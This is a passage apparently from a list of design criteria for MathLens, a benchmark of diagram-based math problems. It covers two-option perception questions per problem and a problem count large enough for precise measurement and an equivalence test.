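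6. **Questions about each fact the solution needs.** MathLens asks about seven such questions per problem, each with two options. A model that guessed would get all seven right less than 1% of the time, so a model that passes them and still fails the problem has probably read the diagram correctly.
7. **Enough problems for the chosen margin.** A larger set makes the other six measurements more precise, and it allows an equivalence test to confirm that a small diagram gain is negligible.
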